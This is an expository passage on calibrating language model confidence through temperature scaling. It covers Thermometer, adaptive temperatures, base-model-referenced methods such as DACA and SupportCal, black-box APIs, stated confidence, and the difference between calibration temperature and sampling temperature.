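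The next-token probability after a chain of reasoning can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 chains conclude "B" and 20 conclude "C". After each chain, the model may give the matching letter a probability near 1, even though it chooses B only 60% of the time. A single temperature would lower the confidence of both groups equally. Comparing several chains shows how the answers split, but it requires running the model several times.

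### Temperatures for many tasks

People use one language model for many tasks, often without labelled examples for any of them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says that a temperature fitted to one dataset transfers poorly to others, which it calls a significant drawback. It proposes training the model and a shared temperature together.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model frozen and trains a small network on many labelled tasks to predict the temperature. The network takes the language model's internal features for each prompt and outputs a number, and the average of these numbers over a task's prompts is the task's temperature. Training adjusts the network to lower the log loss at that temperature. For a new task, the engineer needs only unlabelled prompts.

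They tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, by training on 56 subjects and testing on the remaining one. The averages for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B were:

| Correction | ECE | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.260 | 1.760 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | 0.119 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 1.220 |
| Temperature fitted to the test subject's own labels | 0.062 | 1.205 |

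The last row is a lower bound, since that temperature was fitted to the test data. The plain temperature from other subjects achieved 91% of the possible improvement in log loss, and Thermometer achieved 97%. On 23 more varied tasks, the two were about equally good for this model. Ordinary temperature scaling overtook Thermometer once about 30 labelled examples were available.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) give each token its own temperature, which an extra layer computes from the model's internal state. As with a single temperature, the most likely token stays the same. They fit the layer to general instructions and answers, using ordinary log loss when the model's top token is right and a uniform target distribution when it is wrong.

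On MMLU, the adaptive temperature lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature fitted to the same general data only reached 0.270. With ordinary log loss, the adaptive version reached 0.226, so much of the gain came from the unusual loss. The single temperature was also at a disadvantage because it was fitted to ordinary text, where most tokens are not answers to questions. When Shen and colleagues tested the same model with a single temperature fitted to other exam subjects, the ECE was 0.119, although they measured it somewhat differently. Fitting the temperature to similar questions may therefore matter as much as making it adaptive.

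### Borrowing confidence from the base model

If no labels exist, the well-calibrated base model can serve as a reference. The simplest method is to run both models on unlabelled questions and choose the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. For example, if the post-trained model's logit for one of two options is 4 higher than for the other, and the base model gives that option a probability of 0.75, the best temperature is about 3.6.

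Fitting a post-trained model's temperature to match its base model's probabilities fails when the two models disagree. If the post-trained model prefers A on a two-option question while the base model gives B a probability of 0.7, no temperature can bring A below 0.5. The closest match is an infinite temperature, so such questions raise the fitted temperature and leave the model underconfident. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only to questions on which the two models agree, a method they call DACA. On MMLU, DACA lowered the ECE of a post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with the few available labels per subject reached 9.7%.

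DACA discards the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree, which for the median model were 29% of MedMCQA and 47% of MathQA. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight. Suppose the base model gives its own choice a probability of 0.5 and the post-trained model's choice 0.4, a ratio of 0.8. If the same ratio averages 0.6 in several other base models, the question counts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 times as much as one on which the models agree. Across 12 models on MedMCQA, the average ECE was 31.9% without correction, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal.

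These methods work only as well as the reference. On a three-class sentiment task, SupportCal still left an average ECE of 15.1%, against 16.6% for DACA. *DiCal* (2026) proposes another successor, but on a model with 32 billion parameters the new method lowered ECE only from 11.3% to 9.2%, and DACA only to 11.0%. A small labelled sample would at least reveal such failures, and with a few hundred labels, ordinary temperature scaling is probably the safer choice.

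### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some companies offer a language model only through an online interface, which may return the probabilities of a few top tokens or none at all. Temperature scaling can use probabilities instead of logits, so a partial list is often sufficient. If the interface returns 0.90 for "A", 0.06 for "C" and 0.02 for "B", but leaves out "D", the probability of "D" is between 0 and 0.02. At T = 2, the confidence in "A" is then between 0.64 and 0.71. The missing option matters more at high temperatures.

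The base model of a commercial system is usually unavailable too, but a different base model can replace it. Luo, Wang and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small open base models. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%, and the best-calibrated base model gave the best result.

If the interface returns only text, the engineer can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. With 50 samples, an estimate of a true share of 0.7 will typically be off by about 0.06. She can then mix in a little of the uniform distribution, so that no share is exactly 0 or 1, and fit a calibration map to the results.

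Asking the model to state its confidence takes a single call but works less well. On MedMCQA, the stated confidence of the 12 models had an average ECE of 38.3%, worse than their uncorrected token probabilities. Averaging over five generated answers reduced it to 29.7%. Fine-tuning can also make stated confidence worse. In one case from *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of stated confidence by 14.7 points, and a gentler method raised it by 9.1. A map fitted to labelled examples can correct the average confidence, but if a model gives "90%" for nearly every answer, the map can do little to separate the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

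### The temperature that users set

Language models also have a temperature setting for generating text. It uses the same formula as a calibration temperature, but users choose it by taste, and it changes which tokens the model samples. A calibration temperature changes only the reported probabilities.

Confusing the calibration temperature with the sampling temperature can cause large errors. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) fitted a calibration temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions. When a model generates text, it chooses among its whole vocabulary. If the right next token has a probability of 0.99 and 100,000 others share the rest equally, a temperature of 3.3 lowers the right token's probability to about 0.001, and the text becomes nonsense.

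The sampling temperature also distorts any confidence based on counting samples. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it produces the first one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. A calibration map fitted to counts at one temperature will therefore generally be wrong at another. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

Mattei and Loureiro argue that a higher temperature does not necessarily make text more diverse, contrary to a common claim. It makes each next token more uncertain, but it can also make the model more likely to choose an early token that leads to a more predictable continuation. Suppose a model begins with "A" 90% of the time and then continues in one of 100 equally likely ways. Otherwise it begins with "B" and always ends the same way. At T = 2 it begins with "B" 25% of the time, and the entropy over complete texts falls from 4.47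 to 4.02.
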